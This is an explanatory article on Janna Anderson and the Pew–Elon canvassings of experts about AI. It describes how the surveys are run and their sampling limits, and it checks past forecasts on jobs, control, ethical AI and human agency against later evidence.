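# Janna Anderson and the Pew–Elon Expert Canvassings on the Future of AI

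## Janna Anderson, the Elon center and how the canvassings are done

Janna Anderson is a professor of journalism at Elon University in North Carolina and the co-founder and senior researcher of its Imagining the Digital Future Center. Since 2004 she and Lee Rainie, now the center's director, have been asking technologists, scholars, business people and activists how they expect digital technology to change people's lives, usually a decade or more ahead. Each round, which they call a canvassing, is an online questionnaire sent to invited experts and others. The results describe only the people who answered. Until 2023 the series was a joint project with Pew Research Center, the American polling organization where Rainie then worked. The first rounds were about the internet in general. In the round published in 2014, one of the eight questions was about artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs.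 AI has been the main subject since late 2023.

Anderson worked as a journalist for twenty years before 1999, when Anderson finished a master's degree at the University of Memphis and joined the Elon faculty, according to Elon University's staff profile, *Janna Anderson*. From 2003 to 2023 Anderson combined teaching with contract research for Pew, writing the questions, sending them out, sorting the answers and drafting the reports. Rainie is also a former journalist, and was managing editor of *U.S. News & World Report* for twelve years before spending 24 years at Pew, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Lee Rainie*. Their shared background shows in the method, which resembles a reporter's round of interviews more than an opinion poll. Older descriptions of Anderson as director refer to the present center's predecessor, the Imagining the Internet Center, whose archive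 Anderson still manages.

### From old predictions to new ones

The series grew out of a study of the telephone. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), MIT researcher Ithiel de Sola Pool and a group of students read official documents, technical publications, speeches and marketing from around 1900 to learn what effects people had expected the telephone to have. Rainie suggested that Elon do the same for the internet. Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet* dates the suggestion to a campus visit in 2000, while Rainie and Anderson's account in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* (2006) puts it in mid-2001. Connie Book, an Elon colleague and now the university's president, made a first attempt with several hundred predictions from 1993 to 1995.

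In 2003 Pew paid a little over $30,000 for a larger version. According to Elon University, 65 students in a media history course each spent several hours finding and logging predictions, and Anderson then spent six months checking and cleaning the data. The database holds more than 4,200 statements about the internet's future that about 1,000 people made in public media between 1990 and 1995. Anderson's book *Imagining the Internet: Personalities, Predictions, Perspectives* (2005) draws on it.

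The futurist and *Wired* author Bruce Sterling proposed that Elon and Pew move from collecting old forecasts to questioning current experts. In Pew Research Center's 2006 report, Rainie and Anderson reasoned that if experts had been so thoughtful in the early 1990s, they should be equally insightful now. This argument is a little generous, because a database of published remarks contains what somebody once thought worth printing, and a reader who already knows how things turned out will notice the good guesses first. Still, the database gave the two researchers a list of names. They tracked down most of the people in it, added others, and in 2004 asked them all to assess a set of predictions about the coming decade. The second round, in 2005 and 2006, drew 742 respondents.

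Alongside the canvassings, Anderson led student video teams that recorded more than 6,000 interviews at 29 technology policy events between 2005 and 2018, many of them at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting. The dean of Elon's School of Communications cut funding for these trips in 2018–2019, which left the canvassings as the center's only continuing work.

Pew's part ended with [a report of June 2023](#) on the best and worst changes expected by 2035.

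Rainie had by then decided to move. On February 29, 2024, Elon relaunched the center under its present name with Rainie as director, as Elon University's *The Future of AI* describes. The Imagining the Digital Future Center says that Pew no longer takes part in canvassing experts. In *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) count 49 reports from the Pew years and call their own the 52nd. There are more reports than rounds because one round can produce several reports, and the round of late 2023 was the 17th.

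### One canvassing, step by step

Anderson and Rainie start each canvassing with a core list of people they know from earlier rounds, including some from the 1990s database, and add specialists for each new topic. For *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, Smith, Anderson and Rainie (2014) wrote first to the accumulated list of experts, then to email lists of internet analysts such as the Association of Internet Researchers, and finally to the Pew internet project's own mailing list. The report therefore describes the people invited as experts and "members of the interested public," a phrase that also appears in Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021).

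The people on the list may then pass the link to anyone they think would be interested, and the authors acknowledge that this could have a "snowball" effect. Forwarding brings in people the list would miss, but nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so an exact response rate can't be calculated.

The questionnaire usually begins with a forced choice, a question with two or more set answers. In 2006 the choices concerned whole scenarios for 2020, each combining several ideas, and the authors conceded that respondents sometimes agreed with only most of a scenario. Later questions were narrower. The 2014 round asked whether AI and robotic devices would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025." The 2021 report is based on a yes-or-no question about whether most AI systems would follow ethical principles focused primarily on the public good by 2030. By 2026 the researchers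 had replaced yes and no with scales. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* reproduces these scales, one of which offers four levels of resilience, from "very" to "not at all," plus a "not sure."

After choosing an answer, respondents are asked to explain it in writing, and the authors consider these explanations the main purpose of the canvassing. What respondents have just read can influence what they write. In the 2023 round, they saw every multiple-choice question before they reached the essay prompt, as Rainie and Anderson (2024) note. In the 2026 round, they also answered questions about eight "dimensions of resilience," from emotional steadiness to moral courage. The center left those answers out of its report but published the wording of the list because respondents might have had it in mind as they wrote. More recently,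 some respondents have also had help from AI with their essays. Of 197 essay writers who answered a question about this in 2026, 74% had used no large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, 19% had used one somewhat, and 7% had used one to make a significant difference.

Respondents choose whether to sign their answers. About half of those in the 2014 report stayed anonymous, and they could describe their background instead. Anonymity probably lets people who worry about their employers' reactions speak somewhat more frankly, but it also means readers can't check the expertise behind an unsigned remark.

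The researchers then sort the answers into themes, lightly edit some answers, and write the report around quotations. The 2014 and 2021 method statements give no coding rules and no measure of whether two readers would have sorted the same essays alike. In 2026 Anderson and Rainie used LLMs to suggest broad themes and to help organize more than 300 pages of text, but made the final choices themselves. The themes are therefore editorial judgments about what many people wrote, and the reports seldom give a number for "many". Readers can check these judgments against the full responses. The researchers posted complete sets of signed and anonymous responses online for the 2014 and 2021 reports, and the 2026 report runs to 376 pages because it prints the essays in full.

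### Who answers

Turnout has varied a good deal, and so has the list.

| Report | Invited | Answered at least one question | Answered on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | over 12,000 | 2,551 | 1,896 on AI and jobs |
| 2021 | over 10,000 | 602 on ethical AI | 602 |
| 2024 | 2,000 | 328 | 166 in writing |
| 2026 | over 4,000 | 386 | 251 in writing |

Measured against direct invitations alone, the canvassings drew roughly 21 answers per hundred in 2014, 6 in 2021, 16 in 2024 and just under 10 in 2026. The 2021 rate understates participation because the 602 respondents are only those who answered the questions on ethical AI; a companion report from the same round drew on 915 people. The 2026 count of written answers includes people who wrote a sentence or two. Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026) reports a little over 160 essay-length responses.

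Most respondents are North American, and most were men in the one round with a published breakdown by sex. In 2014, 84% said they were in North America. Asked for their primary area of interest, 19% chose research scientist, 10% author, editor or journalist, 9% entrepreneur or business leader, 8% technology developer or administrator, 8% advocate or activist user, and 7% futurist or consultant. A third chose "other." Smith and colleagues give no breakdown by sex.

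Pew Research Center's profile of the 2021 respondents is 70% men and 30% women, with 77% based in North America. Professors and teachers made up 37%, research scientists 14%, futurists and consultants 13%, technology developers and administrators 9%, and entrepreneurs and business leaders 8%. Pew gives the base for these figures as 591 people, or 65% of respondents, but 65% of 602 is about 391. Since 591 is about 65% of the 915 respondents in the wider round, the profile most likely describes that larger group. By 2026 the North American share had fallen to 62% of the 269 people who gave a location.

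The respondents are therefore an opt-in sample. They chose to take part and were not drawn at random from a known population, so no margin of error applies. People with strong feelings about a topic are more likely to spend an hour writing about it, and some take part repeatedly. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, and the Columbia computer scientist Henning Schulzrinne are among the named respondents in 2014, 2021 and 2024. Comparisons over time are even less reliable because the list of people invited changes. For the 2026 round the center added 2,000 names in the second half of 2025, about half of the list, and sought out AI executives, AI critics and scholars of resilience. If respondents sound gloomier in one round than in another, this may reflect a change in who was asked rather than a change in experts' views.

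### Votes and probabilities

The percentage of experts who answer "yes" is a poor guide to how likely they think an outcome is. Suppose each of 100 people thinks an outcome is 60% likely. The form has no box for 60%, so all 100 may tick "yes," making the vote unanimous even though every voter considers the outcome far from certain.

The error can also go the other way, with a majority ticking "yes" while the group's average probability is below 50%. Suppose 60 people tick "yes" and 40 tick "no." If the first group thinks the outcome 55% likely and the second thinks it 5% likely, the average probability is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 5%, or 35%. If the two groups' estimates are 95% and 45% instead, the average is 75%. In general, if everyone ticks the answer they consider more likely and a share *s* ticks "yes," the average probability can be anywhere from *s*/2 to (1 + *s*)/2, which for a 60% vote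 is 30% to 80%.

Because respondents never gave probabilities, when the date arrives we can check whether the majority picked the right side, but not whether respondents were well calibrated, that is, whether things they considered 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. The 2026 scales don't fix this, since respondents used them to answer how soon or how much, rather than how likely.

### Are they experts on AI?

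Many of the respondents do not work on AI, and the profiles make it hard to say how many do, because "AI researcher" is not among the published categories. The signed respondents of 2021 include Sam Adams, an AI research scientist at RTI International, but also a policy director at the American Library Association and the director of the Orwell Foundation. The mix matters for questions about how fast machines will improve, where a media historian's guess deserves little weight. But most of the canvassing questions are social, such as whether companies will put the public good before profit or how workers will react to being replaced, and it is not obvious that a machine-learning engineer knows more about these than a sociologist or a lawyer. Pew did survey AI specialists as a separate group in 2024, and published the results in 2025.

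Anderson and her coauthors have never claimed to measure expert opinion at large. The 2014 report describes its results as "not projectable to any population" beyond the respondents, and the 2021 report calls its sample "nonscientific, nonrandom, opt-in." They also did not set out to produce forecasts in the strict sense. In 2006 they explained that they had written their scenarios "to inspire the illumination of issues," and called the written explanations the survey's most interesting product. Judged as a collection of arguments, a canvassing needs range more than representativeness, so the mix of respondents is an advantage. But the titles make a larger claim than the method statements do. *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted* generalizes about experts from the responses of 602 people who answered an email.

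### Anderson's own views

Anderson has published far more of other people's expectations than personal ones. The fullest statement of Anderson's own views is a short essay written for Elon's annual President's Report in about 2018. *Code-Dependent* describes a worldwide system of AI-based software, databases, cameras and sensors that is "glitchy and hackable," and adds, "We blindly depend upon it." Anderson argues that people are letting this technology work its way into their lives until they cannot thrive without it. The essay warns that "we may fall victim to a tomorrow we never saw coming" without foresight, by which Anderson means spotting problems early enough to choose differently.

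The essay warns of dependence on fallible systems but gives no date or probability for that future. An earlier piece, from 2015, suggests a similar concern in its title, "The Robot Takeover is Already Here," and in its subtitle, which says roughly that machines don't need superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level) to replace people with overwhelming effect.

In press release quotations, by contrast, Anderson usually speaks for the respondents. In the 2026 release from Elon University, Anderson attributes to "these experts" the fear of a "cumulative reallocation of human agency," a gradual loss of people's ability to make and control the decisions that shape their lives. In the next sentence, Anderson warns that this drift can look like progress but "has a price," without attributing the warning to the experts. It may still be a summary of their essays, but it is also very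 close to what Anderson wrote in 2018.

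## Expert forecasts for 2020 to 2026, checked against events

### Losing control by 2020

In the 2005–2006 round, Rainie and Anderson asked respondents whether they agreed with a scenario in which, by 2020, "intelligent agents and distributed control" would cut people out of activities such as surveillance, security and tracking. Technology "beyond our control" would then create dangers and dependencies that nobody would recognize until they were impossible to reverse. Of the 742 respondents, 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% gave no answer, according to Pew Research Center.

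Opinions differed partly by profession. Many engineers and computer scientists rejected the scenario, often because of the phrase "impossible to reverse," while many sociologists, government workers and network policy makers thought parts of it deserved serious discussion. Fred Baker, then chairman of the Internet Society's board, argued that until a computer can stop anyone from pulling its plug, it will "never be completely out of control." The writer Howard Rheingold replied, in effect, that power grids were already too complex to control predictably at all times, which is why sections of them fail, and that computer-run systems would be far more entangled in 15 years.

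Baker and Rheingold weren't quite addressing the same question, because Baker had in mind a machine that somebody can switch off and Rheingold had in mind a system that nobody fully understands. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, came closest to combining their arguments, writing that people always have control but often choose to give it up, as when an airline agent explains that "the computer won't allow it."

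It is hard to say who was right. A respondent could reject the whole scenario over one phrase, and "some key activities" could mean two or two hundred. The worst problem is the claim that nobody will recognize the dangers in time. If people in 2020 saw no irreversible dependency, that might mean there was none, or it might mean that the scenario was coming true. On a plain reading the 54% look right, since people had not visibly lost control of any such system by 2020, but the wording lets those who agreed with the scenario dispute this. Like the other scenarios, it was written to provoke discussion, and Pew Research Center noted that its writers did not consider it the likeliest future.

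Some of the written answers are easier to check. Michael Dahan, a professor at Sapir Academic College in Israel, wrongly predicted that every newborn in industrialized countries would be implanted with a tracking chip before 2020. Arent Greve of the Norwegian School of Economics expected a milder version of the scenario and put its probability at about 30%.

### Robots and jobs by 2025

For the narrower 2014 jobs question, Smith and colleagues asked whether "networked, automated, artificial intelligence (AI) applications and robotic devices" would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025." Of the 1,896 people who answered, 48% said yes and 52% said no. If they chose the outcome they thought more likely, the average probability they gave to a net loss of jobs could have been anywhere from 24% to 74%.

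Those who said no relied mostly on history. Vint Cerf wrote that technology had always created more jobs than it destroyed and that somebody would have to make and service the new devices. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft pointed out that the number of jobs had grown with the population, from hundreds of millions to billions. Others thought the deadline was too close. Jari Arkko, then chair of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, expected some of the technology to take a long time to deploy widely. Still others believed that machines would continue to lack empathy, creativity and judgment.

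Those who said yes thought the historical pattern would break. Mark Nall, a program manager at NASA, argued that farm machinery had displaced farm workers but created factory jobs making the machines, whereas robots and AI were versatile enough to affect many sectors at once. Tom Standage of *The Economist* said earlier revolutions were slower and moved people from one kind of unskilled work to another, while this one threatened skilled jobs such as legal clerk. Many of those who said yes worried more about the quality of jobs than the number. Justin Reich of Harvard expected badly paid service jobs to replace mid-level ones.

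The two camps disagreed about whether AI resembles earlier machines. If AI can also do the new work it makes possible, the historical record is a poor guide.

John Markoff, a science writer at *The New York Times*, objected that the question left out the accurate answer, "too hard to predict." Markoff expected "a vast displacement of labor" within a decade, but asked who, 15 years earlier, would have guessed that search engine optimization would become a significant job category. This is a good objection, because respondents can often see which existing jobs a machine threatens, but estimating the net effect on employment also requires counting jobs that don't exist yet.

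In *A critical review of Pew's survey on automation and jobs* (2014), Doug Hill, who blogs about the philosophy of technology, called Markoff's remark the smartest in the report, but he doubted that all the respondents had real expertise and complained that some of their answers made little sense. He criticized Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, for citing dishwashers and vacuum cleaners as welcome "job displacement," objecting that technology has also made many jobs duller, such as those in factories and call centers. Hill also noticed that the new jobs respondents described were often in computing, so people with good jobs would increasingly be working to eliminate other people's jobs. Amy Webb, a consultant, had written, for example, that technology now needed "an army of talented coders."

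Hill thought the near-even vote showed how poorly anyone could foresee the outcome. Walter Frick drew the same conclusion in *Harvard Business Review* that month, under the headline "Experts Have No Idea If Robots Will Steal Your Job." This conclusion goes a little too far, since an even split could also come from two confident groups, one of which was right. The vote does show that a reader could not have learned the answer by counting experts.

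### What happened to jobs

The 2025–2026 evidence shows no mass displacement across the workforce as a whole. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no "discernible disruption" to American jobs since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 (reported in Fortune, 2025). Most of the shifts in the mix of occupations were already under way in 2021.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, a large payroll company. From January 2021 to June 2026, they followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people in any given month. Employment at these firms rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The sample leans toward large firms, and it probably overstates growth because it includes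 only firms that survived.

The results are very different for people starting their careers. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% over the same period in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the three least exposed fifths. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). In July 2025, closer to the canvassing's deadline, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly reduced employment by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

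Whether AI caused this is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, while other critics pointed to overhiring in the technology sector, remote work and the aftermath of the pandemic. The literature review in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) includes another objection, that a general hiring slowdown can look like a decline specific to junior jobs. Young workers are mostly recent hires, so their numbers fall first when firms stop recruiting. The same review cites a 2025 study by Bharat Chandar, who co-wrote the payroll paper, that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations in the government's Current Population Survey.

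Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede much of this. They call their results descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the diverging trends began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. In their favor, the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a similar contrast. The effects look minimal in broad surveys, but early signs of disruption appear among entry-level workers in detailed payroll data.

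Counting layoffs doesn't settle the matter either. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, and estimated that construction jobs connected with data centers had risen 319,000 above trend since 2022. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, explains that subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give AI's net effect on jobs. The layoff count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and the construction figure is a deviation from a trend, in work that ends when the building is finished. Using its own model, Goldman estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June 2026.

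Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US give a much larger estimate. They calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its 2005–2019 growth. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But the researchers caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

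The data can't settle the 2014 question as Smith and colleagues worded it. They asked about robots and all automated software, with no starting year and no country, while most of this research concerns generative AI in the United States since late 2022. An answer would also require knowing how many jobs there would have been without the technology, which payroll data don't show. The question was only whether the technology would displace more jobs than it created, so a net loss of one job would make "yes" as correct as a net loss of 50 million. Goldman's estimate would narrowly favor the 48% if it held for the whole economy and for the years before 2025. But many of the 48% also feared masses of unemployable people and a breakdown of the social order, which had not happened in the United States by the end of 2025.

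The reasons people gave are easier to judge than their votes. Arkko was right that deployment would be slow. Even in late 2026, only 25% of American business establishments used AI, according to Census Bureau figures cited by Lichtenberg. Standage was right to focus on skilled office work. Webb's army of coders now looks less safe, since unemployment is higher among young tech workers than among tech workers overall. The argument from uniquely human abilities has held up worst. Pamela Rutledge, a media psychologist, said machines wouldn't be able to do things like thinking, creativity, problem-solving and innovating, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems matched or beat professionals on nearly half of a set of economically valuable tasks.

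Respondents also forecast daily life in 2025. Cerf predicted that searching Google would become more like a dialogue, and it has. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, predicted that teenagers would no longer deliver pizzas, but they still do. For *Digital Life in 2025*, a companion report from the same round, 1,867 people answered an open question about the internet, and many expected it to become "like electricity," less visible but more important.

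### Three reports from 2017

In 2017 Pew and Elon published three reports based on questions they had asked in the summer of 2016 about roughly the next ten years, which have now passed.

In *Code-Dependent*, Rainie and Anderson asked whether algorithms, the step-by-step rules by which software sorts information and makes decisions, would have a positive or negative overall effect on individuals and society. Of 1,302 respondents, 38% expected the good to outweigh the bad, 37% the reverse, and 25% an even balance. Later data can't show which group was right, because the answer depends on how one weighs benefits such as faster medical diagnoses against harms such as unfair loan refusals.

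In the jobs training report, 70% of 1,408 respondents said that new education and training programs would emerge within ten years that could successfully train large numbers of workers for the jobs of the future, and 30% said they would not. This forecast sounds more testable, and new programs have appeared, but "successfully" and "large numbers" have no agreed threshold. The weak hiring of young people in exposed occupations is a bad sign for the optimists, though it may reflect a shortage of openings more than a shortage of skills.

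Only the third report, *The Internet of Things Connectivity Binge*, has a clear result. Rainie and Anderson asked whether attacks and hacks would lead significant numbers of people to disconnect over the next decade, as cars, medical devices and household objects went online. Of 1,201 respondents, 85% expected people to become more connected and 15% expected many to disconnect. The majority was right, but this was the easiest of the three forecasts because it only required an existing trend to continue.

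Two other reports asked respondents for an overall judgment of good or bad. In the 2012 report on big data, 53% expected the analysis of huge data sets to be a large benefit to society by 2020, while 39% expected it to be a large negative. In the "new normal" report of 2021, 47% of 915 respondents thought life in 2025 would be mostly worse for most people than before the pandemic, and 39% thought it would be mostly better. Scoring either forecast would first require agreement on what counts as better.

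### The look back of December 2020

In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) chose eight of the project's own forecasts for 2020, described what had happened since, and interviewed nine of the original respondents. The table below compares the full wording of each scenario with the evidence they collected, so some of its verdicts are stricter than theirs.

| Forecast for 2020 (round) | Majority view | Outcome |
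|---|---|---|
| Internet use makes people smarter (2009–10) | 81% agreed | Cannot be decided; no agreed measure |
| The internet makes people much more tolerant (2007–08) | 56% disagreed | Probably right |
| Western tech firms must follow norms protecting citizens from their governments (2011) | 51% agreed | Wrong |
| English displaces some languages (2005–06) | 57% disagreed | Cannot be decided from the data given |
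| Virtual reality beats the "real world" for productivity (2005–06); augmented reality is popular (2007–08) | 56% and 55% agreed | Wrong on both |
| Work and personal time merge, "and that's OK" (2007–08) | 56% agreed | Right about merging; "OK" cannot be decided |
| Mobile service reaches anyone anywhere at very low cost (2005–06) | 56% agreed | Largely right on coverage, wrong on cost |
| Institutions become much more efficient and responsive (2009–10) | 72% agreed | Cannot be decided |

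The subtitle of the look back begins "Many forecasts were on the mark," which is generous. Vogels and colleagues call only one of the eight forecasts "indisputably true," the merging of work and personal time, and they say the pandemic drove many Americans to work entirely from home. But the scenario predicted that knowledge workers would give up the boundary "willingly" and be better off for it, and people working from home because of a lockdown is weak evidence for either claim.

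Vogels and colleagues judge those who doubted the language forecast "somewhat accurate," but they also report that English made up about 45% of internet content in 2005 and that 61% of websites used it in December 2020. These are different measures, and neither shows whether any language has lost speakers to English.

The interviews may also make the forecasts look better than they were, since the authors introduce several of the nine interviewees as people who had seen the future clearly. They praise one of these, the internet strategist Louis Nauges, for anticipating the effects of mobile connectivity. Nauges was right that mobile internet would dominate, but he also predicted that by 2020 most mobile networks would provide at least one gigabit per second "anywhere, anytime," which they did not. The interview with the futurist Jamais Cascio is the most useful because he admitted a mistake.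 He had argued that the internet would sharpen people's minds, but said that the effect on emotion was "something I entirely missed."

Vogels and colleagues don't explain why they picked these eight forecasts. Their introduction mentions that the 2005–2006 round asked whether people could control technology, but they never return to that scenario, the one most relevant to AI. They also omitted a clear miss from 2006, when 52% of respondents agreed that by 2020 city-states, corporate groupings and other new organizations would replace national boundaries. But they omitted a success too. In *The Future of the Internet III* (Anderson and Rainie, 2008), 64% of the expert respondents favored the idea that people would commonly operate devices by talking, touching and typing in the air, and talking and touching were both ordinary by 2020. The selection therefore doesn't look designed to make the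 forecasts seem more accurate, but eight forecasts that Vogels and colleagues chose and graded themselves can't provide a success rate for the series.

Some of the dates in the summary are wrong too. Vogels and colleagues date the question about English to 2011 there, but to 2005–06 in the detailed discussion. The earlier date is correct, because Pew Research Center printed the same scenario, with the same 57% disagreeing, in its 2006 report. The summary also dates the question about responsive institutions to 2005–06, while the detailed discussion dates it to 2009–10. The later date must be right, since that question is not among the seven scenarios of 2006. These errors don't affect the percentages, but they make the English forecast appear to reach about five years less far ahead than it did, and the institutions forecast about four years further.

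## Expert forecasts for 2030 to 2040

Most of the respondents' predictions about AI since 2018 concern 2030, 2035 or 2040, so nobody can check their accuracy yet. For now, readers can judge only the questions and the reasoning behind the answers.

### Better off by 2030?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans*, Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger (2018) asked respondents to choose between two forecasts for 2030. Of 979 respondents, 63% chose the forecast that AI would most likely "enhance human capacities and empower them," leaving most people better off than in 2018. The other 37% chose the forecast that AI would reduce "human autonomy and agency to such an extent" that most people would not be better off.

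The question combined well-being and autonomy, so it had no answer for someone who expected AI to make people healthier and richer but less free, or for someone who thought people would keep their autonomy but lose their jobs. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, was confident that AI would both enhance people's abilities and diminish their autonomy, and called whether they would be better off "a separate question." Panagiotis Metaxas, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, imagined cheap food and entertainment making most people materially better off while robot policing and a lack of private communication kept them from organizing. If "better off" is read as materially better off, this bleak future fits the answer chosen by the 63%.

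Asking for the "most likely" outcome also leaves out how good or bad each outcome would be. Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts put the chance that AI would leave everyone worse off below 50%, but thought the possible loss so large that AI might still be bad on average, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose there is a 70% chance of gaining 1 unit of well-being and a 30% chance of losing 10. The weighted average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3, but a respondent who believed these numbers should still choose "better off" because it is the more likely outcome.

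Erik Brynjolfsson, who later co-wrote the payroll study of young workers, thought it more likely than not that people would use AI to make the world better, and said they could virtually eliminate global poverty. But he warned that AI could also concentrate wealth and produce more horrifying weapons. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued that automation lowers costs, which increases demand and therefore employment, citing Amazon and FedEx as examples.

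Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation expected AI to concentrate power and wealth in a few American and Chinese monopolies. Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation explained why AI might do this when earlier networking technology had not. The price of network components fell at the same rate for everyone, but better AI needs more data, and personal data is expensive to acquire. Tom Slee, a product manager at the software company SAP, described how surveillance could grow without anyone intending it. An insurer that uses AI to set prices can make them more accurate with more data on customers' lifestyles, so it keeps asking for more. Once customers know that their choices affect the price, they are less free to choose.

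Most respondents voiced worries whichever answer they gave, and Anderson and colleagues sorted these into five groups:

- **Human agency:** people hand decisions to "black box" tools that they don't understand and can't influence.
- **Data abuse:** companies seeking profit and governments seeking power control most AI tools.
- **Job loss:** AI takes over work, widens economic divides and causes social upheaval.
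- **Dependence lock-in:** people lose the ability to think, act and deal with one another without machines.
- **Mayhem:** autonomous weapons, cybercrime and weaponized information destabilize societies.

As an example of dependence, Daniel Siewiorek of Carnegie Mellon University said that engineers build new systems on top of old ones, and that if people forget how the old ones work, nobody will be able to repair them.

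The three remedies were vaguer. Respondents called for cooperation across borders and interest groups, for policies that direct AI toward the common good, and for economic and political changes that help people "race with the robots." Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, described a more specific positive scenario, in which a company's conversational AI would have something like a trustee's duty to each user, and the company would have to use what people told it primarily for their benefit.

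News coverage made the respondents sound more specialized than they were. Kelleher (2018) called them "AI experts" in the opening sentence of *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, a Fortune article, and The Hill's *Pew study* used the same label. Anderson and colleagues did invite AI researchers, but of the 519 respondents who described themselves, 33% were professors or teachers, 17% research scientists and 8% technology developers or administrators, and AI specialists again had no category of their own. The Fortune headline also misstates the result, because the 37% said most people would *not be better off*, which includes staying the same. The futurist Frank Feather, for example, expected AI to have no major widespread effects by 2030.

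### AI for the public good by 2030?

In the summer of 2020 the researchers asked whether, by 2030, most of the AI systems used by "organizations of all sorts" would follow ethical principles "focused primarily on the public good." According to Pew Research Center, 32% of the 602 respondents said yes and 68% said no.

This is a very high standard. A bank could test its loan software for racial bias, explain every refusal and allow appeals, and still run the software mainly to make money. Someone who expected every bank to behave this well could still reasonably answer no. The report's title mentions only "ethical AI design," which makes the 68% who answered no sound more pessimistic about ethics than their answer implies.

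Many of the doubters' arguments were about incentives. David Karger, a computer scientist at MIT, expected most users of AI in 2030 to be companies focused on profit, as they were in 2020. He thought this would change only if the public acted, through laws limiting what companies may do for profit and government funding of public goods. Chris Savage, a lawyer in Washington, pointed out that building ethics into AI takes time and money and brings developers no evident return.

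Others doubted that people could agree on what ethical AI is. Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon argued that a system might be ethical under one framework but not another, and that the two sides in a war were unlikely to share a framework. Dan Wallach of Rice University described a technical obstacle, which is that a credit-rating system may still infer race from income and postal address after developers remove race from its training data.

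Some experts were hopeful. Brad Templeton, a former chair of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that bias is easier to fix in software than in people, who find it nearly impossible to correct their biases even when they know about them. Ethan Zuckerman of MIT thought activists had raised the alarm unusually early, citing campaigns against facial recognition. Susan Etlinger, a technology analyst, expected norms on bias and transparency to spread as seatbelts and airbags had. Shneiderman suggested putting a flight recorder in every robot and AI system so that investigators could learn from failures, as they do in aviation.

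Templeton gives a fair answer to Wallach, at least where somebody has noticed the bias, but not to Karger, because a company that can fix a problem may still have no reason to pay for it. The seatbelt comparison has the same weakness, since governments had to require seatbelts.

### In control by 2035?

In *The Future of Human Agency*, Anderson and Rainie (2023) asked whether by 2035 designers would build AI systems "to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of 540 respondents, 44% said yes and 56% said no. They answered in the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

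Those who said no gave three main reasons: powerful companies and governments have little incentive to give users control, people prefer convenience, and the systems are too complex for most users to direct. Savage, answering again, suspected that most systems would come from organizations that want to steer people's decisions. Paul Jones, an information scientist at the University of North Carolina, noted that people can already override a search engine's default settings but almost never do. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft described a case in which an algorithm had wrongly dropped a store from Amazon and even the people responsible could neither understand the error nor fix it.

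AI researchers and companies openly aim to build systems that match or exceed human performance. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, thought this goal led "inexorably to the diminishment or replacement of human agency." This doesn't depend on greed or laziness, because if a system makes better decisions than its user, even a well-meaning designer has a reason to leave the user out.

Those who said yes cited markets, regulation and the limits of AI. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation think tank, argued that people would be able to override most automated decisions, and that companies could not sell systems that failed to improve people's lives. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy predicted that within a decade laws would require human oversight, and that authorities would shut down systems that did not comply. Steven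 Sloman, a cognitive scientist at Brown University, thought people would hand over routine decisions but keep the hard ones, such as whether to go to war, because these involve disagreements about values.

Atkinson's market argument is strongest when the people a system affects are also its customers. Drivers can stop using a bad navigation app, for example, but prisoners can't choose a different parole algorithm. Templeton similarly wrote that unless AI has its own agency, systems will follow the wishes of whoever deploys them, who may not be the person using them. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University thought the real question in 2035 would be "which humans are in control."

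The answers are also hard to compare because the question was about design. If companies build an easy override that nobody uses, people are able to control the technology but don't. Anderson and Rainie later asked ChatGPT the same question, and it answered "highly likely."

### Shorter looks at 2035 and 2040

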